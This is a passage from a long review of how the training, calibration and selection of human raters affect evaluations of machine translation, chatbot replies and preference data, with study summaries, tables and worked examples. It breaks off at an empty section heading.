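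The comparison between different raters is also uneven. For the simpler scheme, the researchers compared two of their own runs. For MQM, they compared their run with an older one that used different software and showed the translations in a different order. Raters in the older run marked more than six times as many errors. Some of the low MQM agreement must come from these differences rather than from the categories.

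A simpler task can raise measured agreement partly because raters have fewer details to match. When MQM raters repeated their work, 16.9% of the errors they marked matched earlier ones in position and severity, and 11.6% also matched in category. Ignoring category would therefore raise the reported agreement without any change in the raters' judgements. But this doesn't explain the correlations in the table, because an error's category had no effect on its MQM score in this experiment. Letting raters choose scores freely may affect those correlations more than removing the categories.

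The researchers also planted errors by replacing part of a translation with random words. Raters using the simpler scheme gave the damaged version a lower score in 86% of cases, compared with 78% under MQM. But they marked the damaged words in only 56% of cases, compared with 76% under MQM. The simpler task therefore seems good for scoring systems but worse for finding exactly what is wrong with them.

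Both schemes put pairs of systems in the same order as the older MQM run 94.9% of the time. That result is useful for projects that can't find or afford specialists, whom the researchers paid twice as much per hour. The raters trained in MQM were doing a harder job, so the result doesn't show that the training is useless.

### Professionals and crowd workers

*Experts, Errors, and Context* (Freitag, Foster and colleagues, 2021) came closer to separating the effect of the raters from that of the task. It re-evaluated ten translations of the same texts, some by people and some by machines, from a 2020 competition. Crowd workers and professional translators rated them on the same scale from 0 to 6, and another group of professionals used MQM. The following ranks are for five of the ten translations from Chinese into English.

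| Translation | Crowd workers, 0–6 scale | Professionals, 0–6 scale | Professionals, MQM |
|---|---|---|---|
| First human translation | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Second human translation | 7 | 2 | 2 |
| VolcTrans | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| DeepMind | 3 | 8 | 8 |
| THUNLP | 1 | 7 | 7 |

Changing the people altered the ranking more than changing the task did. Across ten Chinese–English translations, crowd workers and professionals who used the same scale put 17 of 44 pairs in opposite orders, leaving out one tied pair. The two groups of professionals, who used different schemes, didn't reverse any. For English to German, crowd workers and professionals reversed three of 45 pairs, and the two groups of professionals reversed one.

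Some of the crowd's reversals may be noise. Its average scores for the Chinese–English translations ranged only from 4.83 to 5.11, and each passage got one crowd rating, compared with three from professionals. But noise less convincingly explains the crowd's ranking of a German translation that a linguist had paraphrased to make it less literal. Professionals ranked it third on both schemes, above every machine, while crowd workers ranked it fifth and it came last in the original competition. Freitag and colleagues think that crowd workers prefer literal translations because they are easier to check.

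Professional translators have years of education and practice, and their employers have selected them, so the difference between them and crowd workers is not the effect of a training session. The result shows that the choice of raters can change which system is rated best, but not whether an hour of instruction would bring crowd workers' ratings any closer to those of professionals.

Even trained specialists differed in severity. For Chinese to English, the strictest MQM rater gave an average of 6.27 penalty points and the most lenient gave 3.50. The researchers kept these differences from distorting the ranking by having each rater score all ten versions of a document.

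The 2026 study of human and machine interpreters combined expertise with calibration, so it can't separate the two either.

### Which comparisons isolate training

To isolate training, a study has to compare similar people who do the same task and differ only in their preparation. None of the comparisons in this table does so:

| Comparison | What differed apart from training |
|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues: eight chosen workers and 276 others | Test results, stamina and practice |
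| Mitra and colleagues: trained and control groups | A pass mark |
| Ouyang and colleagues: screened and unscreened labelers | A screening test and possibly the outputs |
| *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*: experts and non-experts | Experience and selection for accuracy |
| Kocmi and colleagues: two translation schemes | The task and the raters' backgrounds |
| Freitag and colleagues: professionals and crowd workers on one scale | Education, selection and ratings per passage |

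The Czech experiment isolates the effect of feedback, and the controlled experiments with workplace role plays and medical examiners largely isolate the effect of a short course as a whole. Only the Czech readers judged text from a language model, and they were trying to identify its author, not rate its quality.

A project that already uses a qualification test could separate the effects of teaching and selection with little extra work. It would randomly assign half the candidates to take the test before the tutorial and half to take it afterwards. The difference between the two groups' average scores, counting everyone who started, would show how much the tutorial changed scores. In the group tested first, the difference between the average for those who passed and the average for the whole group would show the effect of the pass mark, although the project would need a second set of items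 to remove the effect of lucky scores.

With 200 candidates, the number Zhang and colleagues tested, each half would have 100 people. If individual scores typically differ from the average by 15 percentage points, the project would have an 80% chance of detecting a teaching effect of 6 points. The project would also need to record how many people quit in each half, because a long tutorial can drive away careless candidates before the test.

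## Do worked examples and practice items shift the scores?

A tutorial can change models' scores as well as how much raters agree. If it lowers one model's scores more than another's, it can also change the models' ranking.

Preparation can move scores in four ways. Raters may score closer to a number they have already seen (*anchoring*). They may judge an answer more harshly after a very good practice item, or more kindly after a bad one (*contrast*). Practice can also change what raters expect of models, and it can draw their attention to one kind of fault and away from others. Experiments with chatbot replies and machine-written stories have tested anchoring and contrast. Most of the evidence on expectations and attention comes from related tasks.

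### A reference answer worth 100 points

Santhanam, Karduni and Shaikh (2020), in *Studying the Effects of Cognitive Biases in Evaluation of Conversational Agents*, randomly assigned 77 crowd workers to rate chatbot replies with or without an anchor. Each worker read three chatbots' replies to each of 50 Reddit conversations and rated each reply's readability and coherence with any number they liked. Workers in the anchor groups also saw a person's reply to the same conversation, with a score of 100 for both qualities. Some workers rated both qualities on one screen and others on separate screens.

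| | No reference | Reference worth 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Average rating, one screen | 58.9 | 72.9 |
| Average rating, separate screens | 61.3 | 69.0 |
| ICC for readability, one screen | 0.74 | 0.92 |
| ICC for coherence, one screen | 0.76 | 0.86 |
| ICC for readability, separate screens | 0.87 | 0.84 |
| ICC for coherence, separate screens | 0.15 | 0.73 |

The reference raised average ratings by 14 points on one screen and 8 on separate screens. Agreement rose in three of the four comparisons. Santhanam and colleagues suspect this is partly because anchoring pulls raters towards the same number.

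The higher ratings are not clearly wrong, though. When raters can pick any number, one person's 50 may mean the same as another's 80, and a reference gives them a common standard. But the researchers gave every human reply 100, regardless of its quality, so a chatbot reply that is as poor as the human one also deserves 100.

Workers who saw the number also saw the text, so the experiment can't separate their effects. The averages combine all three chatbots, so they don't show whether the reference changed how the chatbots ranked. A worked example in a tutorial may shift scores less than the reference did, because it is usually gone by the time the real task starts, while the reference stayed on screen throughout.

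Seeing an earlier judgement can also improve raters' marks. In *MQM Re-Annotation* (2025), translation raters corrected error marks made by software. In nearly every comparison, the corrected marks agreed better with a reference than marks made from scratch did. People had made the reference by checking human marks a second time.

However, people miss some kinds of mistakes in suggestions more often than others. In *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025), 2,784 crowd workers checked figures that an AI had supposedly read from companies' tables of greenhouse gas emissions. The workers caught 82% of suggestions with a wrong digit but only 31% of those that broke a rule from the tutorial. Nobody did the task without suggestions, so some of this difference may be because the rules were hard. Still, raters may well overlook a wrong score in a worked example if the score breaks a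 subtle rule.

### Good and bad neighbours

*The Perils of Using Mechanical Turk to Evaluate Open-Ended Text Generation* (Karpinska, Akoury and Iyyer, 2021) measured how scores for a model's stories changed when raters could also see stories written by people. Reddit users had written stories in response to 200 prompts, and GPT-2 generated stories from the same prompts. Three crowd workers scored each story from 1 to 5 on four qualities, and every run of the task used new workers. Three English teachers later rated the same stories.

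| Average score | Grammar | Coherence | Relevance to the prompt | Likability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crowd: human stories alone, three runs | 3.86–4.00 | 3.92–4.11 | 3.46–3.71 | 3.37–3.73 |
| Crowd: GPT-2 stories alone | 3.94 | 3.82 | 3.44 | 3.42 |
| Crowd: human stories beside GPT-2's | 3.83 | 3.83 | 3.49 | 3.48 |
| Crowd: GPT-2 stories beside human ones | 3.82 | 3.39 | 2.70 | 2.99 |
| Teachers: human stories | 4.50 | 4.38 | 3.82 | 3.69 |
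| Teachers: GPT-2 stories | 4.56 | 3.73 | 2.54 | 2.96 |

Workers who saw only GPT-2's stories scored them almost as highly as other workers scored human-written ones. When workers saw both kinds side by side, GPT-2's score for relevance fell by 0.74 points, while the score for human stories hardly changed. One average score varied by as much as 0.36 points when an identical task was repeated on three different days, so a change of workers alone probably doesn't explain the fall in relevance. The falls of 0.43 in coherence and likability are less certain because they are only slightly larger than that variation.

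The contrast seems to have corrected the crowd's scores. Many of GPT-2's stories quickly wandered away from the prompt, and the crowd noticed this mainly when a better story was next to them. The teachers rated the human stories 1.28 points higher than GPT-2's on relevance. The crowd's gap was between 0.02 and 0.27 points when they rated the stories separately, and 0.79 when they saw them side by side. But the teachers had rated all the human stories a week before they saw GPT-2's, so contrast may have lowered their scores for GPT-2 as well.

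The teachers said they needed 10 to 20 stories to settle on how to use the scale, but most crowd workers rated only one or two. Karpinska and colleagues therefore recommend practice items, though they did not test them. Showing a few human stories in a practice round at the start may shift the scores less than showing a human story beside every machine-written one.

Contrast can be much weaker when the outputs are closer in quality. In *Contrastive ESA*, Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues (2026) had professional translators rate ten Japanese versions of English texts, nine by machines and one by a person. The translators saw between one and four versions at a time. A version scored only about 0.5 points lower on a 100-point scale when the versions shown with it were better.

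Seeing several versions at once had a larger effect on the overall scores. The average across the ten rose by 4 points when raters saw three at a time instead of one. The human translation gained 5.8 points and moved from fifth place to third. This change in rank could be due to chance, because the human translation had been only one point behind third place and Zouhar and colleagues give no margins of error for these averages.

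A rater's score for an item can also be affected by the items before it. Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn (2017), in *Sequence Effects in Crowdsourced Annotations*, examined three crowdsourced datasets and found that a poor item could push the next score up, which is a contrast effect, or down, so that a rater who has just given a low score tends to give another. In *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025), one annotator noticed a contrast effect, in which texts that followed several highly subjective ones seemed more objective than they otherwise might have.

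Each Estonian annotator saw the texts in a different random order, so that no text would always follow a subjective one. This can make annotators disagree, because they read the same text after different texts. A fixed order could raise agreement but make the scores less fair.

To detect drift, experiments on item order also need to show the same item early to some judges and late to others. *AMEL* (2026) had language models judge 21 items in one conversation, with the clearly positive items first and the clearly negative ones last. The share of "no" answers rose from 7% to 100%, which the paper treats as drift. But a perfect judge would also have said "no" more often as the negative items arrived.

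### What raters learn to expect

Practice items show raters how often each answer is right. *Ensuring quality in crowdsourced search relevance evaluation* (Le, Edmonds and colleagues, 2010) tested how the mix of right answers in training affects later judgements. Crowd workers decided whether products matched a search in an online shop. A phone case, for instance, doesn't match a search for "iphone". Of the 255 participants, 116 passed the training, which had 20 items with feedback. More of these items appeared during the main task.

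The researchers randomly divided workers among five versions of the training, each with a different mix of correct answers. In the main task, 83% of the products were "not matching".

| Share of "not matching" answers in training | 8% | 23% | 47% | 56% | 84% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Not matching" products that workers recognised | 70% | 71% | 77% | 80% | 83% |
| Accuracy of the average worker | 69% | 71% | 75% | 76% | 79% |

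Workers for whom "not matching" had more often been the right answer in training later recognised more of the non-matching products. They were also more accurate overall, but this is weak evidence of skill because answering "not matching" every time would have given 83% accuracy, higher than any group's average.

When five workers voted on each product, 87.7% of majority verdicts were correct after the most balanced training, the best result, compared with 85.0% after training with almost the same mix of answers as the real task. The published percentages fit a test set of 600 products, so the difference would be 16 products, too few to rule out chance. The balanced group also had the highest pass rate in training. The experiment is good evidence that the mix of answers influences raters, but it only weakly supports the claim that an even mix is best.

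If eight out of ten practice answers from a chatbot should fail, raters may start the real task expecting failures. Beck and colleagues tested this kind of expectation more directly in their emissions study, where the first three AI suggestions were all correct for half of the workers and all wrong for the other half. The two groups handled the next seven about equally well. The experiment was large enough to detect a two-point difference in accuracy from another change to the task, so a substantial effect is unlikely.

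The workers in the emissions study had to notice the three errors for themselves. Le's workers learned immediately when an answer was wrong, and they had many more training items. Feedback may be what makes raters expect bad answers after seeing a run of them. It may also have had this effect in Clark and colleagues' experiment, where raters gave "human" verdicts less often after practice with examples.

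Raters' existing expectations may be harder to change. About 1,200 of the workers in the emissions study had answered questions about their attitudes to AI a week earlier. Those who liked AI and automation accepted more wrong suggestions, while sceptics were more accurate overall but rejected more correct suggestions. The researchers did not try to change these attitudes, so the result can't show whether a warning about AI errors would make raters more accurate.

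### What examples teach people to look for

Raters may also copy the kind of problem they see in the examples. The clearest evidence comes from crowd workers who wrote test questions for language models. *Don't Blame the Annotator* (Parmar, Mishra and colleagues, 2022) compared the examples in the instructions for 14 datasets with the questions the workers then wrote. On average, 73% of a dataset's examples shared a simple word pattern, such as "how long did", and about 61% of the workers' questions followed it.

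People might use some of these patterns even without examples, because they suit the task. To check, the researchers asked ten graduate students to write questions from instructions with and without examples. For one task, 68% of the questions followed the usual pattern when the students had examples, compared with 38% when they had none. For the other task, the figures were 32% and 8%. With examples, the number of different patterns fell from 10 to 4 for the first task and from 9 to 5 for the second.

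Rating differs from writing, and ten students are a small sample. But raters who mark errors or explain scores have to decide what to look for, just as writers have to decide what to ask. If all three worked examples contain an invented fact, raters may search every answer for invented facts and pay less attention to missing steps.

The variety of examples may matter more than their number. The datasets in which workers overused a pattern had relatively many examples in their instructions. Parmar and colleagues suggest building a varied pool of examples and showing each worker a different random sample.

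Detailed instructions can also make raters find more faults in general. Before their main experiment, Zouhar and colleagues compared the older instructions for marking translation errors with a new version. The new version added rules, such as treating unsupported text as a major error, a more detailed tutorial, and descriptions of five score ranges. With it, raters marked 3.5 errors per passage, up from 2.8, and the average disagreement between two raters' scores fell from 15.9 to 13.4 points out of 100.

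The raters had experience with the old instructions but not the new ones, so familiarity doesn't explain the improvement. But the new version also changed the rating screen, and nobody established whether the additional errors were real.

Even the order of questions can direct raters' attention. *Evaluating Optimal Reference Translations* (2023) notes that nearly all its raters scored six features before giving an overall score, which may have tied the overall score to those features. *Annotation Sensitivity* (2023) describes an earlier experiment on labelling tweets. People who answered two questions on one screen called 40.0% of the tweets offensive, compared with 33.8% in one version that asked the questions in a set order. A practice round that always presents the criteria in the same order could have a similar effect.

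### Criteria that change during the work

Raters keep learning from the outputs after the practice round ends. In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar and colleagues (2024) found that people revise their criteria as they grade, which the paper calls *criteria drift*. The researchers watched nine software practitioners use a tool that turns a person's grades into automatic checks. In the standard task, the practitioners thought aloud while grading some of GPT-3.5's attempts to pick out well-known people, companies and other named things from 100 tweets.

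Five of the nine participants wanted to add criteria when they came across new kinds of bad output, and the same five also reinterpreted existing criteria. For example, two of them at first failed any output that included something other than a proper noun. After seeing how common this was, they decided that only most of the items had to be proper nouns.

If a team grades one model's outputs under the strict reading and then another's under the lenient one, the second model will pass more often even if the two are equally good. Some participants went back and changed their early grades, which solves the problem if they recheck everything. One instead twice failed an output that seemed acceptable, to stay consistent with earlier grades, so those two grades no longer reflected what the person thought.

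Shankar and colleagues did not measure how far scores moved, and their participants could choose their own criteria. Raters with a fixed rubric can't add criteria, but they can still reinterpret a word such as "relevant" after seeing a range of answers. One participant said the group should have had to look at 20 outputs before choosing criteria. This is another reason to hold a practice round without correct scores, so that raters can do much of their rethinking before the scores count.

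Researchers can hide a few repeated items in the task to find any drift that remains. In *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), a study of a figure of speech in research papers, one annotator gave 61 of 80 repeated passages the same label as before, and the other gave 67. Some inconsistency is normal. *ConSiDERS-The-Human Evaluation Framework* (Elangovan, Liu and colleagues, 2024) cites research in which 65% of people changed a rating when asked again soon afterwards.

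Label changes are more worrying when they go mostly in one direction. The first annotator switched to the label "annoying" three times and away from it four times, which suggests no overall shift. The second used that label for 5.6% of passages from recent papers in one batch and 10.0% in the next, labelled on a different day. Because the passages were in random order, this shift affected all the groups under comparison about equally, but it could still have distorted the overall rate of "annoying" passages.

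### When training reverses a ranking

An invented example shows how training can change which system scores higher. Untrained raters give system A an average of 4.1 out of 5 and system B an average of 3.9. If training makes raters stricter by 0.4 points for both, A still leads, by 3.7 to 3.5. If the training instead stresses factual errors, and A loses 0.6 points while B loses 0.2, B leads by 3.7 to 3.5. The average across both systems falls from 4.0 to 3.6 in either case, so a report that gives only the average change would not show the reversal.

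Whether the reversal is a correction depends on what raters overlooked before training. Suppose the rubric takes off one point for each factual error and one for each important omission. A's answers average 1.2 factual errors each, and B's average 0.4. The untrained raters notice only half of these, which lowers A's score by 0.6 points and B's by 0.2. Omissions lower A's score by another 0.3 points and B's by 0.9, which gives the original scores of 4.1 and 3.9.

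If the raters had already noticed every omission, the training corrected the ranking. They now find all the faults that count under the rubric, and B really has fewer of them. But if they had noticed only half of the omissions as well, A's answers actually contain 0.6 omissions and B's contain 1.8. The training has then fixed one blind spot and left the other:

| What raters notice | System A | System B |
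|---|---|---|
| Half of the factual errors and half of the omissions | 4.1 | 3.9 |
| All of the factual errors and half of the omissions | 3.5 | 3.7 |
| All of the factual errors and all of the omissions | 3.2 | 2.8 |

In this second case, B's lead comes from bias, even though every new deduction is for a real error. Training that covered both faults would put A ahead again, by a wider margin than at the start.

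The reversal would also be a bias if raters began to see errors that weren't there, took off more for an error than the rubric allows, or marked A down without finding an error. In *Evaluating Optimal Reference Translations*, raters sometimes recognised where a translation came from by its quirks, although the researchers had shuffled the versions. If all the faulty practice answers come from A, raters who recognise its style may expect errors in the rest of its answers.

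Researchers can test for these problems by having experts count the faults in a random sample of answers from both systems. If the training worked as intended, A's scores should fall mainly for answers in which the experts found factual errors. A similar fall for A's faultless answers would suggest a bias against A or a general increase in strictness. The experts also need to count omissions, or they will miss the same faults that the raters miss.

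### Balancing the practice items

A balanced practice set for systems A and B could have six answers from each system: two with a factual error, two with an important omission and two with no serious fault. Raters would then practise finding both kinds of fault and would have no reason to associate either with one system. The answers with no serious fault matter because raters who see only bad examples may learn to find something wrong with every answer.

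The set should also include different levels of quality, so that no single score becomes the anchor, and each rater should see it in a different random order. Researchers can tell raters that the mix in the real task may be different, since Le's workers seem to have carried the training mix over into their real ratings. The rubric has to specify how heavily to penalize a factual error compared with an omission, because balancing the set doesn't determine this, and the example scores have to follow the rubric.

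Each rater should score real outputs from both systems in random order, because training can leave raters differing in severity, as it did with the English teachers who scored speech. Song, Riley and colleagues (2025) found in *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment* that raters agreed more when they judged two translations side by side. This format also ensures that each system's output is judged next to the other's. If a team changes the practice items during a project, it should have the earlier outputs rated again before comparing them with new ones.

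A team can also test its own practice set by randomly giving half the raters the balanced set and the other half a set that stresses factual errors, then having everyone score the same outputs. In the invented example, if the balanced set left the original gap intact, A would lead by 0.2 points among raters who practiced on that set and trail by 0.2 points among the others. If individual raters' gaps typically differ from their group's average by 0.5 points, about 25 raters per group would give an 80% chance of detecting this 0.4-point difference.

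## When does higher agreement mean better ratings?

Many projects treat agreement as a goal. They train raters until their scores match, then report a high kappa or alpha as a sign of good data. The argument for this has three premises:

1. A score should depend on the output, not on who rated it.
2. If two raters give the same output different scores, at least one of them has made an error.
3. Training removes such errors.

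If all three are true, raising agreement improves the ratings. Whether they are true depends on the task, and the differences are clearest when comparing raters who check a fact, judge whether advice is safe, or choose the more enjoyable story.

### Checking a fact

In 2018 experiments, Amidei and colleagues asked people whether a passage answered a question. One passage contained the name "Palace of the Four Winds", but the question was about the "Palace of Four Windows". Some raters overlooked the difference and accepted the question. This was a plain mistake, and practice on similar items might make such raters more careful.

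For questions like this, disagreement limits accuracy. When two raters give different answers to a yes-or-no question, exactly one of them is wrong. If they disagree on 20% of items, their error rates add up to at least 20%, so their average accuracy can't be above 90%:

average accuracy ≤ (1 + agreement) / 2

High agreement makes high accuracy possible but doesn't guarantee it. In McCusker and Hauenstein's experiment, explanation raised agreement without improving accuracy. Only a comparison with known answers can show whether training has worked.

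Some questions that look factual also require judgement. One rater thought another passage answered the question of when the first French Bible appeared, but others did not. The passage mentioned a French Bible from around 1294 without saying it was the first. Training could teach raters how much they may infer, but the researcher would have to choose that rule, since neither judgement is a mistake.

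### Judging whether advice is safe

In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three psychiatrists rated 360 responses from four models to invented messages about mental-health problems. After a 90-minute calibration session, in which they did practice ratings and discussed their differences, they scored eight qualities from 1 to 5. The intraclass correlation for a single rater ranged from only 0.09 to 0.30.

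Agreement was lowest on whether a response made the model's limits clear. Psychiatrist C gave a high score only if the response reminded the user that it came from an AI and not a professional, so C gave 92% of responses a 2. Psychiatrist A was satisfied if a response didn't claim to be therapy and suggested professional help. C gave a 2 to 96% of the responses that A gave a 4. Neither had overlooked anything, so the second premise does not hold here.

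Jafari and colleagues conclude that the psychiatrists held incompatible clinical philosophies, which better training could not have reconciled. Their evidence doesn't fully support this. They did not measure agreement before the session, and the psychiatrists would probably have disagreed much less about limits if the rubric had said whether a disclaimer was required. However, that rule would have set a policy without showing which psychiatrist was right.

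The harm scores are harder to interpret because Jafari and colleagues take high scores to mean more harm but also describe 5 as the best score on every scale. C gave the highest averages, 4.73 for severity and 4.78 for likelihood. If high scores mean more harm, this would fit C's strictness elsewhere. But if 5 was best, C was the most lenient rater on harm, and agreement may have been low partly because nearly every response scored well.

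Raters can agree much better on some questions about mental-health safety than on others. In *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions* (2026), four raters had an intraclass correlation of 0.82 when they judged which stage a model had reached in recognising a problem, but only 0.51 to 0.62 for three other outcomes, including the model's recommendations.

A large enough panel can also produce a stable average even when its members disagree. In *Distinct Profiles of Run-to-Run Score Reliability and Expert-Panel Alignment* (2025), eight to ten experts rated each transcript of AI counselling. On four of the five scales, the intraclass correlation was 0.20 to 0.26 for a single expert's ratings but 0.79 to 0.84 for the panel's average. By the standard formula, the average rating from 11 psychiatrists like those in Jafari and colleagues' study would reach 0.8.

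Such an average could help rank models. But if A gives a response 4 and C gives it 2, the average of 3 matches neither rater's opinion. A team deciding whether to release a model would want to know that some psychiatrists consider its responses inadequate.

### Choosing the more enjoyable story

Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, asked 28 people with graduate training in creative writing and 516 college-educated general readers to compare short literary passages without knowing which came from an AI and which from a professionally trained writer. In one condition, the AI models had only instructions and examples. In the other, the researchers had also trained a model on the complete works of the author it was imitating.

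| Judgements of writing quality | Trained writers | General readers |
|---|---|---|
| Kappa, AI with instructions only | 0.41 | 0.08 |
| Share of choices for that AI | about 27% | about 57% |
| Kappa, AI trained on the author's works | 0.67 | 0.12 |
| Share of choices for that AI | 58% | 70% |

The shares for the AI given only instructions are calculated from the published odds ratios. In that condition, trained writers preferred the human passages, while general readers preferred the AI's. A publisher who wanted to know what the public likes would get the wrong answer by relying on the trained writers, even though they agreed with each other more.

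The groups differed in education and in how the researchers recruited them, not in rater training, so the experiment can't show that a training session changes people's taste. But it does show that if a project successfully trained general readers to judge like writers, the AI's share could fall from 57% to 27%, and the project would no longer be measuring what general readers prefer.

The first premise doesn't hold for this task because enjoyment depends on the reader as well as the story. *The Reader is the Metric* (2025) identifies a group of mostly lay readers who value readable text and varied vocabulary, and questions whether average ratings are an objective measure of literary quality.

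Low agreement doesn't prevent researchers from measuring a group's preference. If 500 people each judge one pair independently and 57% choose the AI's story, the margin of error is about 4 percentage points, even if kappa is zero. To estimate how many people prefer each story, researchers need enough readers from the right population.

A kappa of 0.08 could also mean that many readers clicked at random. Amidei and colleagues therefore recommend checking whether each rater is consistent. Readers who choose the same story when they see the pair again later probably have a real preference, but those who often switch may not. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues that researchers should check whether raters have real preferences before treating their disagreement as a difference in values.

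### Guidelines that impose a standard

In *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) argue that a project should decide in advance whether its guidelines will be *prescriptive*, telling raters to apply one written standard, or *descriptive*, inviting their personal judgement.

Researchers randomly assigned 60 crowd workers to three groups of 20. Every group labelled the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not.

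| Group | What raters received | Agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Descriptive | A request for their personal opinion | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Prescriptive | Detailed criteria for hate speech | 93.7% | 0.78 |
| Control | A one-sentence definition of hate speech | 72.5% | 0.15 |

Detailed guidelines raised agreement by about 20 percentage points, but a short definition did not raise it. The comparison with the control group is imperfect because raters in the prescriptive group were also told to judge objectively and disregard their feelings. Still, the result suggests that people given only a brief definition apply their own views.

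Differences in how common each label was do not explain the change in kappa. The published figures imply that the rarer label made up about 17% of labels in the prescriptive group and 20% in the others. In the original dataset, majority votes had classified half of these posts as hateful, so about 30% or more of the new labels in every group must contradict those votes. The prescriptive raters' close agreement with one another doesn't show that their standard was better than the one behind the earlier labels.

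People wrote all the posts, which were no longer than 140 characters. Röttger and colleagues chose posts on which earlier raters had split two to one, and recruited equal numbers of men and women to encourage disagreement. Guidelines would probably raise agreement less on ordinary posts, where raters already agree more. Guidelines may also be harder to write for chatbot answers, which are longer and can be good in one respect and bad in another.

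A company that enforces a content policy needs prescriptive guidelines. Prescriptive guidelines also let outsiders read the standard and object to it, which they can't do when raters settle their differences in a meeting and write nothing down. A researcher who wants to know what users find hateful needs descriptive guidelines. Röttger and colleagues warn against leaving the type of guideline unspecified, because the labels then neither apply one standard nor represent people's opinions.

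### Is agreement overrated?

In *Agreement is overrated*, Amidei, Piwek and Willis (2019) object to judging evaluations of generated text by agreement alone. They reviewed 135 papers with human evaluations. Only 24 reported agreement, and most of the values were below the conventional minimum of 0.67. They argue that this minimum is too strict because two people can validly disagree about whether a text is fluent or useful.

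Forcing raters to agree can also hide differences between readers. In the 2018 experiments, raters who knew the television series *Doctor Who* understood a garbled question about "Time Lords", but other raters did not. A guideline that imposed one answer would have made raters agree on whether the question was comprehensible, even though that depended on the reader.

Amidei and colleagues propose reporting correlation alongside agreement. Agreement measures whether raters give the same scores, and correlation measures whether their scores rise and fall together. Their coefficient is Goodman and Kruskal's gamma:

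γ = (C − D) / (C + D)

Gamma compares C, the number of pairs of outputs that two raters put in the same order, with D, the number they put in opposite orders. It ignores pairs that either rater scores equally. In one dataset, three experts scored 5,822 image descriptions from 1 to 4. Kappa was 0.52, but gamma was 0.98, because the experts differed mainly in how severely they scored. A researcher following the usual rule would discard these scores, although the experts ranked the descriptions very consistently.

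Gamma can overstate how well raters agree. Suppose rater A passes nine of ten responses, and rater B passes only one, which A also passed. They agree on two responses, yet gamma is 1. Gamma ignores any pair of responses that either rater scored the same, so only one of the 45 possible pairs counts, the one made up of the response both passed and the response both failed. Amidei and colleagues acknowledge that gamma tends to be higher than other correlation coefficients.

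Krippendorff's more basic objection to using correlation for this purpose is that it shows whether one rater's scores predict another's, but not whether the same score means the same thing from both. If one rater consistently gives a 2 and another a 4 to equally good responses, a reader can't interpret a score of 3 without knowing who gave it.

Ratings can be unreliable even when one rater's scores perfectly predict another's. In another dataset that Amidei and colleagues analysed, two raters had a perfect negative correlation on one criterion. They ranked the items in opposite orders, so their average score would have been nearly meaningless. Amidei and colleagues say that without a reliability study there is no solid reason to accept an evaluation's conclusions.

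Correlation accounts for some raters being harsher than others, but not for differences in taste. Readers who like different stories will rank them differently, so both agreement and correlation will be low. Researchers still have to decide whether those differences are errors.

### Anthropic's raters in 2022

For an early Anthropic paper, *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022), researchers mostly let crowd workers decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant. The workers chatted with a model and repeatedly chose the more helpful and honest of two responses. In a separate task, they tried to provoke bad behaviour and chose the more harmful response. The researchers hoped that varied data from many conversations would be as useful as a smaller, more carefully checked dataset.

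The raters saw basic instructions, could open a page with worked examples, and got further advice in a group chat. The longer instructions included warnings not to reward invented facts and to be suspicious of web links. Raters still often preferred responses with links that didn't work. This was an error rather than a difference in taste, and practice with feedback might have reduced it.

Anthropic's researchers and the crowd workers agreed on about 63% of roughly 320 comparisons. That would be a kappa of only 0.26 if the two options were equally likely to win. OpenAI's trained raters agreed with its researchers 77% of the time in 2020, but they were comparing summaries, a narrower task. Bai and colleagues at Anthropic also suspect that their sample was unusually difficult.

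Some of the disagreement between the crowd workers and the researchers was probably noise. Anthropic's largest preference model, which was trained to predict the workers' choices, agreed with the researchers slightly more often than the workers did. The workers' individual mistakes may have partly cancelled out over tens of thousands of comparisons.

When Anthropic's workers reviewed one another's conversations, those who often discussed difficult topics tended to get lower agreement scores, because the choices were harder. Selecting workers by agreement would have raised agreement but left the model with less data on these topics. Anthropic instead selected workers mainly for the quality and variety of their conversations.

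Giving raters freedom also didn't make them representative of users. Early in the project, about 20 people produced roughly 80% of the data. Of the 28 regular workers who answered a survey, none was over 54. A project that wants to learn what users prefer has to recruit people like those users, even if it gives them little training.

### Keeping disagreement in preference data

More recent work treats some disagreement as useful information. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) found that most disagreements in the preference datasets they studied came from causes such as unclear tasks or response style, rather than noise. *Beyond Consensus* (2026) distinguishes systematic differences, which a model can learn to predict, from random ones.

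Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, tested whether keeping raters' disagreement changes the trained model. They collected ratings from 1,095 people in the United States and Germany, with about three people rating each response. They used the toxicity ratings to train seven models, handling disagreement in five ways.

| Ratings used for training | Change in toxicity |
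|---|---|
| Every individual rating | −0.242 |
| The average for each response | −0.229 |
| The majority rating | −0.158 |
| One person's rating | −0.146 |
| Only responses on which everyone agreed | −0.039 |

Training only on responses with full agreement worked worst, but that dataset was much smaller because raters disagreed on about 85% of responses. The experiment therefore can't show that unanimous ratings are less useful in themselves. Training on average ratings worked almost as well as training on individual ratings, which suggests that the average toxicity rating for each response may be enough.

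Ali and colleagues also found that women rated the responses as more toxic than men did, and that training on women's ratings produced slightly less toxic models. But alpha was only 0.38 within each group, so balancing a panel by gender would not capture all the differences between people.

*Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025) proposes learning several reward functions (rules for scoring responses) instead of one. If 60% of raters prefer one response to another, about 60% of the reward functions should score it higher. Training the raters to agree beforehand would remove the disagreement this method relies on.

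Keeping disagreement is useful only if the raters resemble the people whose preferences matter. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) calls on developers to release each rater's preferences, and notes that after 2022 the developers of major models almost stopped reporting raters' backgrounds and training. Outsiders therefore can't check whether training or recruitment has moved the ratings away from what users want. A developer could check this by having a sample of untrained users judge some of the same outputs. None of these studies compared raters with users before and after training, so the typical size of the shift is unknown.

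### Choosing preparation by what the score should measure

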